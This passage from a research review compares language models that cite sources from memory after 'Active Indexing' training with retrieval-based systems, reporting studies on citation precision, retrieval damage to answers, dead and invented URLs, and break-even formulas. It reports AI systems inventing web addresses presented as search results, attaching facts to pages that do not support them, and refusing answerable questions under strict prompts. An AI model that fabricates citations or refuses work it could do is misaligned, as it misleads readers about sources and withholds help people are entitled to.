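Within each model family, the larger model cites better on every set. Size does little without the practice material, as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored only 2.3% on SciQAG after Passive Indexing, about the same as the 7-billion one. Size is also not the only factor, since the 8-billion Llama beats the 14-billion Qwen on both single-fact sets. The 3-billion Llama scored low on SciQAG partly because it cited too many papers. It cited the right paper for 32.8% of the questions, but usually listed others with it.

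Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 10 points on ASQA but only about 2 on SciQAG. Each model family has at most three sizes, which is too few to reliably predict how much a frontier model would gain. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the benefit would grow, level off or shrink.

### Is it just more training?

Active Indexing trains the model on about seven times as much generated text as there is in the original collection. Huang and colleagues used models trained only on RepliQA to test whether the improvement came from the extra training or the kind of practice. Repeating the original documents and titles for many more rounds did not help and sometimes made the citations worse. Rewriting the documents in many different ways, without practice in using the titles, also did worse than Active Indexing. With Active Indexing, precision was still rising when the generated text reached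 16 times the length of the original.

A second test on RepliQA shows what goes wrong with repetition. The 7-billion-parameter model had to name a document from progressively less of its text, and this is how often its first choice was right:

| What the model receives | Passive | Passive with repetition | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
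| A question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

Repetition taught the model to recognise whole documents, but this was nearly useless for citation, where it has only a question and an answer, because it had learned each title as the ending of a particular text. Khalifa and colleagues had the same problem when they put the identifier at the end of each biography. Active Indexing also loses accuracy from the top of the table to the bottom, but much less. The last drop, from 66.4% to 54.2%, occurs because the model's own answers are sometimes wrong or incomplete, which makes the source harder to identify.

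Research on learning facts without citations supports the same conclusion. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on repeated statements of a fact with training on varied examples of it, then trains the model on more facts. After repeated statements, the model could no longer answer any form of question about 54 of the earlier facts, compared with three after varied examples. The model still retained some of what it had learned about the lost facts. On average, the statement of a lost fact kept about 69% of its increase in probability from training, but the model tended to answer with the newest fact instead.

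Practice material can be generated on a much larger scale, at least for facts. Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion generated tokens about Wikipedia, over 300 times as much generated text as Huang and colleagues used in their main experiment. The model beat others with hundreds of billions of parameters on factual questions. Whether this approach would also improve citations is an open question.

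The size of the collection may be a harder limit. When the model trained on RepliQA alone, its citation precision was 46.7%, nearly double the 24.4% it reached when the same documents were part of the full collection. In the smaller experiment, the model had only 6,822 titles to choose from, but it may also have trained on more generated text per document, so the figures do not isolate the effect of size. If size explains much of the difference, citing from a collection of millions of documents would be considerably harder.

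### Does the model guess from the titles?

Descriptive titles are easier to learn, but they also make it possible to cite without knowing the source. A model could pick whichever title sounds most like its answer. To see how far guessing could go, Huang and colleagues used embeddings to rank all 6,822 RepliQA titles by their similarity to each question and its answer. They then sorted the questions by the rank of the correct title:

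| How distinctive the correct title is | Its average rank | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Very distinctive (easy) | 2 | 55.9% |
| Medium | 10 | 49.6% |
| Hard | 60 | 40.1% |
| Very hard | 761 | 40.0% |

In more than 90% of cases, at least one wrong title was closer to the question and answer than the correct one, so picking the closest title would usually fail. The model does better when the title reveals the subject, but its precision is still about 40% when hundreds of other titles look like better matches. This is good evidence that it has learned real links between facts and documents.

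Comparing embeddings doesn't rule out guessing altogether, because similarity is a crude measure of what a title reveals, and a model might guess from a name or date that the embedding doesn't capture. The passively trained models had seen the same titles and could have made the same guesses, but they named the right document for no more than 8% of the questions when working from their own answers. Guessing can therefore explain only a small part of the score after Active Indexing, unless the practice material somehow made the model much better at guessing.

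### What still goes wrong

Huang and colleagues inspected a sample of outputs by hand and found several kinds of error. The simplest is a correct answer with the wrong source. For example, an explanation of failing online communities cited a document about the far right in Canada. The model seems to generate the answer and then add a title almost independently of it.

They call another kind of error a *title lure*. When asked how Boston was tackling unequal access to communications technology, the model answered that the city was providing subsidised smartphones and free digital literacy workshops. It cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which has a plausible title but does not support the claim. The correct source was a document about Boston's infrastructure projects. Title lures are more dangerous than obviously unrelated citations because they will convince a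 reader who only glances at the title. The earlier example of the Copenhagen basketball date is similar, except that the wrong source came from another part of the collection.

A bad answer can also have good citations. When asked why so many drugs cause a dry mouth, the model made well-supported statements about which drugs do it and how to manage it, but didn't give the cause. The answer received a perfect citation score but a correctness score of zero. In 6.2% of the RepliQA examples, the model cited the right document but answered incorrectly.

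Lookalike documents also cause errors when software searches the training documents for a source after the model has answered. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, then used separate software to rank the articles by how well they supported each answer. To make the ranking harder, they added decoys that kept an article's subject, style and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts behind the answer. The best standard search method placed a valid source in its top ten 37.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for a ranking model trained on such decoys. Many of the questions were disguised or padded with irrelevant text, which lowers both figures. Still, even software that can compare the documents directly has difficulty telling a supporting document from a lookalike.

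### What the training costs

Training the 7-billion-parameter model with Active Indexing took 320 hours of computing time on Nvidia H200 chips, compared with 43 for Passive Indexing. The 320 hours is modest by industry standards, but the document collection was far smaller than a commercial model's training data, and the total excludes the work of generating 2.75 billion tokens of practice material.

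Training on a narrow set of documents can also damage what the model already knew. Huang and colleagues measured this after training on RepliQA alone, using *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

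| Training on RepliQA | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity on scientific papers | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.71 | 4.61 | 56.0% |
| Documents without titles | 32.15 | 6.65 | 50.8% |
| Passive Indexing | 54.31 | 6.90 | 49.5% |
| Active Indexing | 26.52 | 5.40 | 50.5% |

Active Indexing makes the model much worse at predicting other text and lowers its accuracy on TriviaQA by 5.5 points. Plain training on the same documents without titles lowers TriviaQA accuracy about as much and raises perplexity more, so most of the damage seems to come from the narrowness of the documents and not from learning to cite them. Huang and colleagues argue that the perplexity scores reflect a change of style more than a loss of knowledge, because all the trained models have similar TriviaQA accuracy. Their argument is partly convincing, but those models all score about 5 points or more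 below the original, which suggests that they lost some knowledge. Mixing in more varied text might reduce the loss.

A model that has learned to name its sources may also be more likely to reveal private or proprietary text from them. Huang and colleagues raise this risk as a question for later research but did not measure it.

A model that cites from memory saves computation when people use it, because it doesn't have to read retrieved documents for every question. The retrieval method that Huang and colleagues used for comparison needs about 130 times as many input tokens per question. If a collection is stable and people ask a great many questions about it, these savings could outweigh the one-time computation spent on training. However, the figure counts only input tokens, and the retrieval method's prompt includes three worked examples as well as the retrieved documents, so a retrieval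 system with a shorter prompt would narrow the gap.

Citing from memory is much less suitable for a changing collection. A document can be added to a search index without training the language model, whereas a model that cites from memory needs new practice material and another round of training, which may disturb what it learned before. Some newer work on citation therefore trains the model to search. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model search tools and trained it to find the paper that a scientist had cited in a given passage. Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. The task is too different from question answering for a direct comparison with Active Indexing, but a model that searches can find a paper published after its training ended.

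## How does poor retrieval damage answers and their citations?

Poor retrieval damages answers and citations in three main ways. The search may miss the evidence, its results may distract the model from an answer it already knows, or the model may cite a page the search never returned. Suppose someone asks when Britain and the United States signed the Treaty of Paris, and the search finds nothing about the date. The model might guess a year, or refuse to answer even though it could have given the date from memory. It might also give the right date but attach a web address that doesn't exist.

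### Missing evidence

Models often answer even when the retrieved passages don't contain enough information. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions, and they refused up to 29.7% of the questions for which the passages were sufficient. The paper also cites Joren and colleagues (2025), who found that wrong answers rose from 10.2% of questions with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Passages on the right topic probably make a model more willing to guess, so retrieving a few related documents can lead to more wrong answers than retrieving none.

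A strict prompt produces the opposite problem. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to answer only from the passages, or else reply that it did not have enough information. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model refused all 147 times. When Fasolino removed the passages and let the model use its own knowledge, 83.7% of its answers were correct, compared with 77.6% with ordinary search results. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's team, the San Francisco 49ers, only when it had no passages to rely on. The test used just 37 different questions, so the six-point gap is uncertain, but the total refusal is not. (If a system has to cite its sources, refusing is arguably correct here, since the passages could not have supported an answer.)

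Strict prompts work much less well when the text is misleading than when the evidence is missing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters with an explicit instruction to abstain when necessary. The models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3% when a fluent passage supported a wrong answer.

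Missing evidence also makes much larger models less accurate. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on chemistry questions that require up to four linked facts. On questions that a model could not answer from memory, average accuracy was 77.9% when the search found something on every fact and 49.2% when it missed at least one. The gap ranged from 14.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 41.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Part of the gap may arise because hard questions are also hard to search for.

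### Losing an answer the model knew

Retrieval can also make a model fail on questions that it had answered correctly without help. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, measured this with models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Each model first answered with no documents, which divided the questions into those it knew and those it didn't. Pandey then repeated the questions with passages from a dense retriever, and again with a passage containing the answer placed first. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

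| Passages in the prompt | Correct on known questions | Correct on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary search results | 48.8% | 8.0% |
| Passage with the answer placed first | 58.4% | 14.6% |

The first row follows from how Pandey sorted the questions. Ordinary search results lowered the model's score by 51.2 points on the questions it knew, and even supplying the right passage lowered it by 41.6 points.

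Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how many questions the model already knows. If $k$ is the share it knows, $g$ is the gain on unknown questions and $l$ is the loss on known ones, the net change in accuracy is:

$$\Delta = (1-k)\,g - k\,l$$

The 7B model already knew the answers to 18.5% of the questions. Ordinary search results lowered its score by 51.2 points on those questions and raised it by 8.0 points on the rest, for a net change of $0.815 \times 8.0 - 0.185 \times 51.2$, or about −3 points. When the right passage was always supplied, the net change was about +4.2 points.

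Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the break-even point:

$$k^* = \frac{g}{g+l} = \frac{8.0}{8.0+51.2} \approx 13.5\%$$

With these effects, retrieval lowers accuracy once the model can correctly answer more than about 13.5% of the questions from memory. When the right passage is supplied, the break-even point rises to about 26%. Both numbers apply only to this setup, because a different model or search system would change both $g$ and $l$.

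There are several reasons to think that Pandey's figures exaggerate the damage:

- *The search was very poor.* It covered a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, and a passage with the answer reached the top five for only 16.3% of questions.
- *The scoring was strict.* An answer had to match the reference almost exactly, so "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counted as wrong. Accepting wordy or partial matches would raise the 14.6% in the table to about 21%. Pandey gives no such correction for the known questions, but some of those losses are probably also correct answers in a longer form.
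- *The prompt discouraged the use of memory.* It told the models to answer from the passages. Even with the right passage supplied, 24% of the 7B model's failures were refusals. With ordinary search results, a refusal was often what the prompt required.

The prompt does not fully explain why adding passages lowered scores, though. Pandey also told a 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped and otherwise rely on its own knowledge. The model scored 12.5% on 200 questions, compared with 12.0% under the original prompt and 19.5% with no passages.

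Pandey concludes that adding passages harms models below 7 billion parameters, regardless of the passages' quality. The evidence for this is weak. Of the questions they could answer from memory, the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models still got 7 and 8 percentage points more right when given the correct passage than when given ordinary retrieval results. Those differences were not statistically significant, but there were only about a hundred such questions for each model, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

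A good passage can help small models in some settings. In the earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues, the right passage greatly improved the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, though on multiple-choice questions, where the wording of an answer doesn't matter. But when Pandey gave the similar Llama 3.1 8B ordinary search results, its accuracy fell from 24.0% to 17.5%, so poor retrieval can harm models of this size too.

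Outdated text is especially distracting. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model answered all 74 questions correctly when its notes contained the current fact and some unrelated ones. When an older version of the fact replaced one unrelated note, the model answered only 33 correctly, even though the current fact was still there and the prompt included an explanation of which version was newer. The newer Qwen3 answered 65 correctly. In one item, *The Marriage of Figaro* is credited to Thomas Kyd in the "current" note and to Pierre Beaumarchais, who actually wrote the play, in the "outdated" one. If other items follow this pattern, the outdated notes matched what the models had learned in training, which would have made them harder to ignore.

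### Why larger models lost much less

Astaraki and colleagues measured the same kind of loss in their eleven large models. They call it *parametric memory suppression* and define its rate as:

$$\text{suppression rate} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly from memory but wrongly with retrieval}}{\text{questions answered correctly from memory}}$$

The average was 6.7%, compared with 51.2% for Pandey's 7B model. Individual models ranged from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large.

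The gains were also far larger. Average accuracy rose from 37.2% without documents to 80.9% with retrieval, which implies that retrieval corrected roughly 74% of the questions the models had got wrong. In Pandey's formula, that makes $g$ about 74 points, and $l$ is 6.7. The break-even point would be around 92%, so retrieval would be worthwhile unless the model could already answer more than about 92% of the questions without documents.

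The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Pandey | Astaraki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 360 million to 8 billion parameters, most of them compressed to 4 bits per weight | Eleven much larger models |
| Questions | General knowledge | Chemistry, with up to four linked facts |
| Search | One search, which usually missed the answer | Up to five searches, with a new query each time |
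| Scoring | Near-exact match | A language model that accepts synonyms |

Neither study tested the other's models with its own search method, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. Supplying the right passage to Pandey's 7B model recovered only 9.6 of the 51.2 points, so better passages alone would not close the gap. Among the large models, the suppression rate varied fivefold on the same task, which suggests that the choice of model matters a good deal. The search method probably matters too, since a model that can search again may recover from a bad first result. Such a model also writes a partial answer after each search, which gives it more opportunity to reason.

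Repeated searching has its own risk, which Astaraki and colleagues call a *distractor latch*. The model finds a similar but wrong chemical, such as a benzylic compound when the question concerns a phenoxyl one, and bases its later searches on it. Depending on the model, this happened on 11.1% to 24.2% of questions. On questions that the models could not answer from memory, average accuracy was 30.9% with a latch and 84.8% without one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distractor, because a latched search may also miss the right evidence. But in 87.3% of the wrong answers, on average, the retrieved text contained the correct answer and the model failed to use it properly.

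### Citations that do not match the search

Damage to the answer and damage to its citation don't always go together. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written financial research, contains examples of each occurring without the other. One report said that Britain's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but cited the regulator's real page on the case, which gives the date as 3 November. Another report correctly described Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys, but cited a web address that doesn't work and has no record in a major web archive.

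The first kind of error is common even in systems that find suitable pages. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports. The links from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models worked at least 94% of the time, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts attached to them.

More searching made the citations less accurate. As the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of its cited facts that the pages supported fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Over 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so the models were finding reasonable sources but attaching the wrong facts to them. Part of the decline may come from the scoring, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Reports with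 long stretches between citations would lose marks for sentences that the citation was not meant to support.

Dead links are easier to detect. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked each cited address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They use these definitions:

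- A *non-resolving* address returns an error or fails to connect. They exclude the error code 403, which usually means that a site is blocking automated visitors.
- A *stale* address is non-resolving but has an archived copy, so the page once existed.
- A *hallucinated* address is non-resolving and has no archived copy from any date.

The last group contains the 3% to 13% of invented addresses mentioned earlier. Here are eight of the ten systems, all of which had access to search:

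| System | Addresses | Dead | No archived copy | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

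A stale address suggests that the system used a real but outdated search index. The four GPT models gave no stale addresses, so all their dead links appear to be invented. This suggests that the models wrote some addresses from memory and presented them as search results. Such a link looks to a reader like an external citation but has the weaknesses of a recalled reference.

Gemini's research agent had the highest rate, at 13.3%. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch suggest that an agent that reads many pages may blend parts of their addresses into new ones. OpenAI's agent had a much lower rate, perhaps because it could cite only pages it had visited. The researchers could not check either explanation because they could not see how the systems work inside.

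### What a web archive can show

Chat logs provide a more direct test because they record which addresses the search returned. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected chat histories from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Of the 168,510 addresses that ChatGPT cited, 8,930 had not appeared in its search results. Such citations seem to be getting rarer, as the share that came from search results rose from 92.7% for GPT-4o to 98.5% for GPT-5 and 99.9% for GPT-5.2 (97.5% for its reasoning version).

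Of the 8,930 addresses from outside the search results, 88.8% worked, slightly more than the 86.0% for addresses that the search had returned. Many of the outside addresses pointed to Wikipedia, where page titles are easy to guess and the addresses follow from them. Some may not have come from memory, since a model could also copy an address from the user's message.

The logs also show a serious weakness in the archive test. ChatGPT cited 5,756 dead addresses that its search tool had returned, so the model did not invent them. Yet 3,190 of these, or 55%, had no archived copy, and the test would label them as hallucinated. Among the dead addresses that had not come from search, 56% had no archived copy. In this data, a missing archive record is therefore almost useless for telling whether a link came from the search or from the model.

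This weakens the case against the four GPT models but does not remove it. Together they had only about 109 dead links. If the archive had held copies of 45% of them, as it did for the dead links in ChatGPT's search results, about 49 would have counted as stale. None did, which is unlikely to be chance. But the archive also held copies of 44% of ChatGPT's dead links from outside the search results, so even if the models wrote their links from memory, some of the dead ones would normally have archived copies. The models may have been making up addresses, or the archive check may have gone wrong for this group. Search logs for the same answers could settle the question.

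Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, but some errors make the rates too high and others make them too low. The archive misses many real pages, which raises the rates. An invented address on a site that blocks automated visitors would go undetected, which lowers them. The researchers opened a sample of blocked addresses in a full browser and classed 99.7% as "not dead". For most of these, the browser reached only a paywall or a blocking page, which shows that the site exists but not that the specific page does. The 3% to 13% is best understood as the share of links that are dead and have no archived copy, only some of which are invented.

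### Repairing dead links

A system can remove most dead links by checking them before it gives its answer. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch wrote a small program called urlhealth that requests each address and reports whether it is live, dead with an archived copy, probably invented or impossible to classify. They gave it to three models as a tool, so that each model could replace bad links and check the new ones. On 435 questions written by experts, the share of dead links in the final answers fell sharply:

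| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These figures count only links that the program could confirm as dead. It could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mainly because of blocking, paywalls and timeouts. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links from their earlier tests in a full browser, 11% were dead. The true rate after the repair is therefore probably somewhat above 1%, though still much lower than before.

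The repair also depends on how well the model uses the tool. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the checker but kept returning links that the checker had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead.

A more direct solution is to let the system cite only addresses that its search returned, as Huang and colleagues limited their models to real titles. That would prevent invented addresses, but a checker would still be useful for stale ones. Neither method tests whether the page supports the claim. A model could replace a dead link with a live page on the same subject that lacks the fact, and the urlhealth experiment did not measure how often this happened. The February 2024 date in the Amazon report would have passed both checks because its link led to a real page that the search could easily have found.

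## When does memory beat retrieved evidence?

Memory beats retrieved evidence when the search usually fails and the model knows many of the answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a model that answered from memory probably did better when at least three of the five supplied documents came from the weaker retriever. Retrieval did better in most other tests, often by a wide margin.

### The break-even inequality

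Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, express the choice as an inequality. For a given question, a system should search only if:

$$P_{\text{ret}} \cdot P_{\text{gen}} > P_{\text{param}}$$

- $P_{\text{ret}}$ is the chance that the retriever returns the right passages.
- $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the chance that the model answers correctly once it has them.
- $P_{\text{param}}$ is the chance that the model answers correctly from memory.

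Suppose the search finds the date of the Treaty of Paris 60% of the time, and the model uses the passage correctly 80% of the time. Searching then gives the right date 48% of the time. A model that would give the right date from memory 50% of the time should skip the search.

$P_{\text{ret}}$ depends on the search system, while the other two terms depend mainly on the model. $P_{\text{gen}}$ also depends partly on the search system, because it falls when the system returns distracting passages along with the right one.

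The inequality applies to each question separately, so an average over many questions can hide the cases where memory is better. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on five question sets, and retrieval raised its average accuracy from 22.8% to 35.8%. But retrieval lowered its accuracy on the questions where it was most confident, as measured by the probability it gave to its own answer.

The inequality also assumes that a model never answers correctly when the search fails. This assumption did not hold in *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026), where GPT-5 Mini answered questions about company financial reports. From memory, it got 42.3% right. The top ten search results contained all the necessary facts for 42.5% of the questions, averaged over nine retrievers, so under the inequality, retrieval could at best have tied with memory. Accuracy with retrieval was 55.9%, which means the model answered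 at least 13% of the questions correctly with incomplete evidence.

Some of those answers probably came from memory and others from partial evidence, since a question could require up to four facts and the search might find only three. When GPT-5 Mini knew the answer but the search was incomplete, it answered correctly about half the time on financial, legal and patent questions. On Wikipedia questions, it did so only 9.6% of the time, because it tended to defer to the retrieved text or abstain. The assumption is nearly right for Wikipedia questions but badly wrong for the other three types.

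A more general version adds $P_{\text{miss}}$, the chance of a correct answer after the search has failed:

$$P_{\text{ret}} \cdot P_{\text{gen}} + (1 - P_{\text{ret}}) \cdot P_{\text{miss}} > P_{\text{param}}$$

If the right passages help the model ($P_{\text{gen}} > P_{\text{miss}}$), this gives the minimum success rate that the search needs:

$$P_{\text{ret}} > \frac{P_{\text{param}} - P_{\text{miss}}}{P_{\text{gen}} - P_{\text{miss}}}$$

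A model that can fall back on its memory after a bad search has a higher $P_{\text{miss}}$, so it can tolerate a worse retriever.

### From poor to good retrieval

Huang and colleagues compared two systems at different levels of retrieval quality. The memory-only system is a model trained with Active Indexing that answers and cites without any documents. The retrieval-only system receives three worked examples and five documents, and cites from those documents.

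The documents were drawn at random from each retriever's top five, so a quality of 0.2 means one document from the dense retriever and four from BM25. The memory-only scores are the same at every quality level because that system is not given the documents.

Huang and colleagues plotted both answer correctness and citation F1. They report that memory-only did better when retrieval was poor and retrieval-only did better when it was good, without distinguishing between the two measures. Their most detailed figures are for answer accuracy on RepliQA, the questions about invented documents:

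| Share of questions | Quality 1.0 | Quality 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only retrieval is right | 38.6% | 9.9% |
| Only memory is right | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Both are right | 23.6% | 9.9% |
| Both are wrong | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| **Retrieval-only accuracy** | **62.2%** | **19.8%** |
| **Memory-only accuracy** | **31.9%** | **31.9%** |

The paper groups the questions that both systems got right with those that both got wrong. This group makes up 53.1% of the questions at the higher quality, and both systems answered 44.4% of it correctly, which gives the 23.6% in the table ($0.531 \times 44.4$). At the lower quality, the group makes up 68.1% of the questions, with 14.5% correct, which gives 9.9%. Each system's accuracy is then the questions it alone got right plus the questions both got right:

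$$\text{Quality 1.0:} \quad 38.6 + 23.6 = 62.2 \qquad 8.3 + 23.6 = 31.9$$

$$\text{Quality 0.2:} \quad 9.9 + 9.9 = 19.8 \qquad 22.0 + 9.9 = 31.9$$

Which system scores higher depends only on the *conflict slices*, the questions that exactly one system gets right, because questions that both get right add the same amount to each score. With good retrieval, only retrieval is right more than four times as often as only memory is, but with poor retrieval, only memory is right more than twice as often as only retrieval is.

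Even at a retrieval quality of 1.0, the retrieval-only system missed about a quarter of the questions that the memory-only system got right (8.3 of 31.9). A hybrid system could therefore, in principle, beat both.

### Where the lines cross

Huang and colleagues don't give a crossing point for accuracy, but a straight line between the two retrieval-only scores provides an estimate. Accuracy rises by 42.4 points as quality rises by 0.8, or 53 points per unit of quality. Setting the line equal to the memory-only score gives:

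$$19.8 + 53\,(q - 0.2) = 31.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.43$$

The number of dense documents has to be a whole number. Based on the line, retrieval is at about 30.4% with two dense documents out of five, slightly below memory, and at about 41% with three, well above memory.

There is some reason to expect a nearly straight line. Each RepliQA question has one reference document. If the dense retriever has found it, a random draw of two of the retriever's five documents includes it 40% of the time, and a draw of three 60%, so the chance of having the evidence rises linearly with retrieval quality. If both retrievers have found the document, however, a mix of two dense and three BM25 documents would miss it 24% of the time, assuming independent draws, and accuracy would dip below the line in the middle. Even if such documents are as common as the two measured scores permit, the crossing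 moves only to about 0.46. Chance variation in a test of 1,000 questions could move it by about 0.05 in either direction.

This estimate is for answers, and retrieval may overtake memory at a different retrieval quality for citations. On RepliQA, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a citation precision of 24.4% and a recall of 25.7% after Active Indexing. That gives an F1 of about 25, which is 7 points below its answer accuracy. If the retrieval-only system cites the right document about as often as it answers correctly, retrieval would overtake memory on citations at a retrieval quality of around 0.3. Whether that assumption holds depends on how often the system ignores the right document or cites extra ones.

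### How far the result applies

The quality scale is a rough substitute for retrieval noise because every document comes from the same fairly clean collection, with no false or outdated pages added. The experiment mostly tests what happens when evidence is missing. The value 0.43 also depends on how well these two retrievers work on these questions, and BM25 is sometimes the better one, as it was on SQuAD in Karpukhin and colleagues' earlier comparison. A team with a different search system should compare accuracy with and without retrieval on its own questions instead of using 0.43 as a threshold.

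Several features of the experiment favour memory:

- *The collection is fixed.* The model has trained, with extensive practice material, on every document that a question might require. Outside the experiment, users also ask about documents that appeared after training.
- *Only the memory-only system had training for the task.* Its instruction tuning included 1,000 example questions from each question set, whereas the retrieval-only system had just three worked examples in its prompt.
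- *Guessing raises the memory-only score.* A Qwen model that had never trained on the invented documents, only on how to answer and cite, still got 24.2% of the RepliQA questions right by the same lenient scoring.

At a retrieval quality of 0.2, retrieval-only accuracy was 19.8%, lower than that of a model that could not have known the documents and answered without them. The poor documents may have led the retrieval-only system to a wrong answer or discouraged it from guessing. Active Indexing scored less than 8 points above guessing. It improved citation precision much more, so citation precision is a better measure here of what the model learned from the documents.

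Using a shared collection may matter less than it seems. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on web text and then gave them search results from either text the model had trained on or new text. For models of 728 million parameters or more, searching the old text gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of searching the new text. A model can therefore gain from retrieving text it has already trained on, because it may not be able to recall a fact it has seen once. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer and did not test citations.

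### Separating evidence from knowledge

When retrieval gets worse, the evidence is present less often, but this doesn't change whether the model can answer from memory. Shen and colleagues combined three sets of factual questions and gave each question five Wikipedia passages, with at least one supporting the answer in one version and none in the other. They also sampled several answers and background passages from each model without retrieval, and counted a question as answerable from memory if any of these was correct.

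They then tested several methods, including two that represent the extremes:

- *RECITE* writes five passages from memory, answers the question from each one and takes the most common answer. It cites only its own recited references.
- *FRONT* is a model trained to pick out quotes from the retrieved passages and base its answer on them. It cites only retrieved text.

These are the accuracies with Llama-3.1-8B:

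| What is available | RECITE (memory) | FRONT (retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and knowledge | 61.4% | 72.1% |
| Evidence only | 1.0% | 64.3% |
| Knowledge only | 61.5% | 48.6% |

The way Shen and colleagues sorted the questions almost guarantees the 1.0%, since the model had already failed to answer these from memory. The other rows are more informative. When the model knew the answer, retrieved evidence added about 11 points over memory, but FRONT scored about 13 points below memory if the evidence was missing.

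FRONT still answered 48.6% of the questions correctly when none of its passages supported the answer. Most of those correct answers must have come from the model's memory, even though FRONT can cite only retrieved text. A few of the passages may have contained the answer after all, because Shen and colleagues found some correct answers (under 5%) on questions where neither evidence nor knowledge should have been available. Citation quality fell more than answer accuracy, with the share of sentences fully supported by their citations dropping from 48.0% to 31.6%. FRONT refused to answer only 2.6% of the questions where it had neither evidence nor knowledge.

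These scores fit the more general inequality. For questions that the model knows, $P_{\text{param}}$ is 0.614, $P_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.721 and $P_{\text{miss}}$ is 0.486:

$$P_{\text{ret}} > \frac{0.614 - 0.486}{0.721 - 0.486} \approx 0.54$$

Retrieval therefore beats memory on these questions if the search finds the evidence at least 54% of the time. If $P_{\text{miss}}$ were zero, as Chen and colleagues assume, the required rate would be 85%. A system that used the simpler inequality to decide when to search would rely on memory far too often on them.

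The search can succeed much less often and still be worthwhile when the model doesn't know many of the answers. Suppose the model knows half of them and gets about 1% of the rest right without evidence. Average accuracy across the two groups is then 31% from memory, 68% from retrieval with evidence and 25% from retrieval without evidence. Retrieval is more accurate overall even if the search succeeds only about 15% of the time, so an unreliable search can be worthwhile without memory being very poor.

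With Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, FRONT beat RECITE by 56.1% to 44.4% even when only the model's knowledge was available. The larger model doesn't necessarily have a worse memory. Shen and colleagues counted a question as known if just one sampled passage or answer was correct, while RECITE needs the correct answer to be the most common. The larger model's known questions may include more that it answers correctly only occasionally. FRONT can also draw on the larger model's memory when its passages fail. The result is therefore weaker evidence about memory in general than about RECITE's way of using it.

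### Well-known subjects

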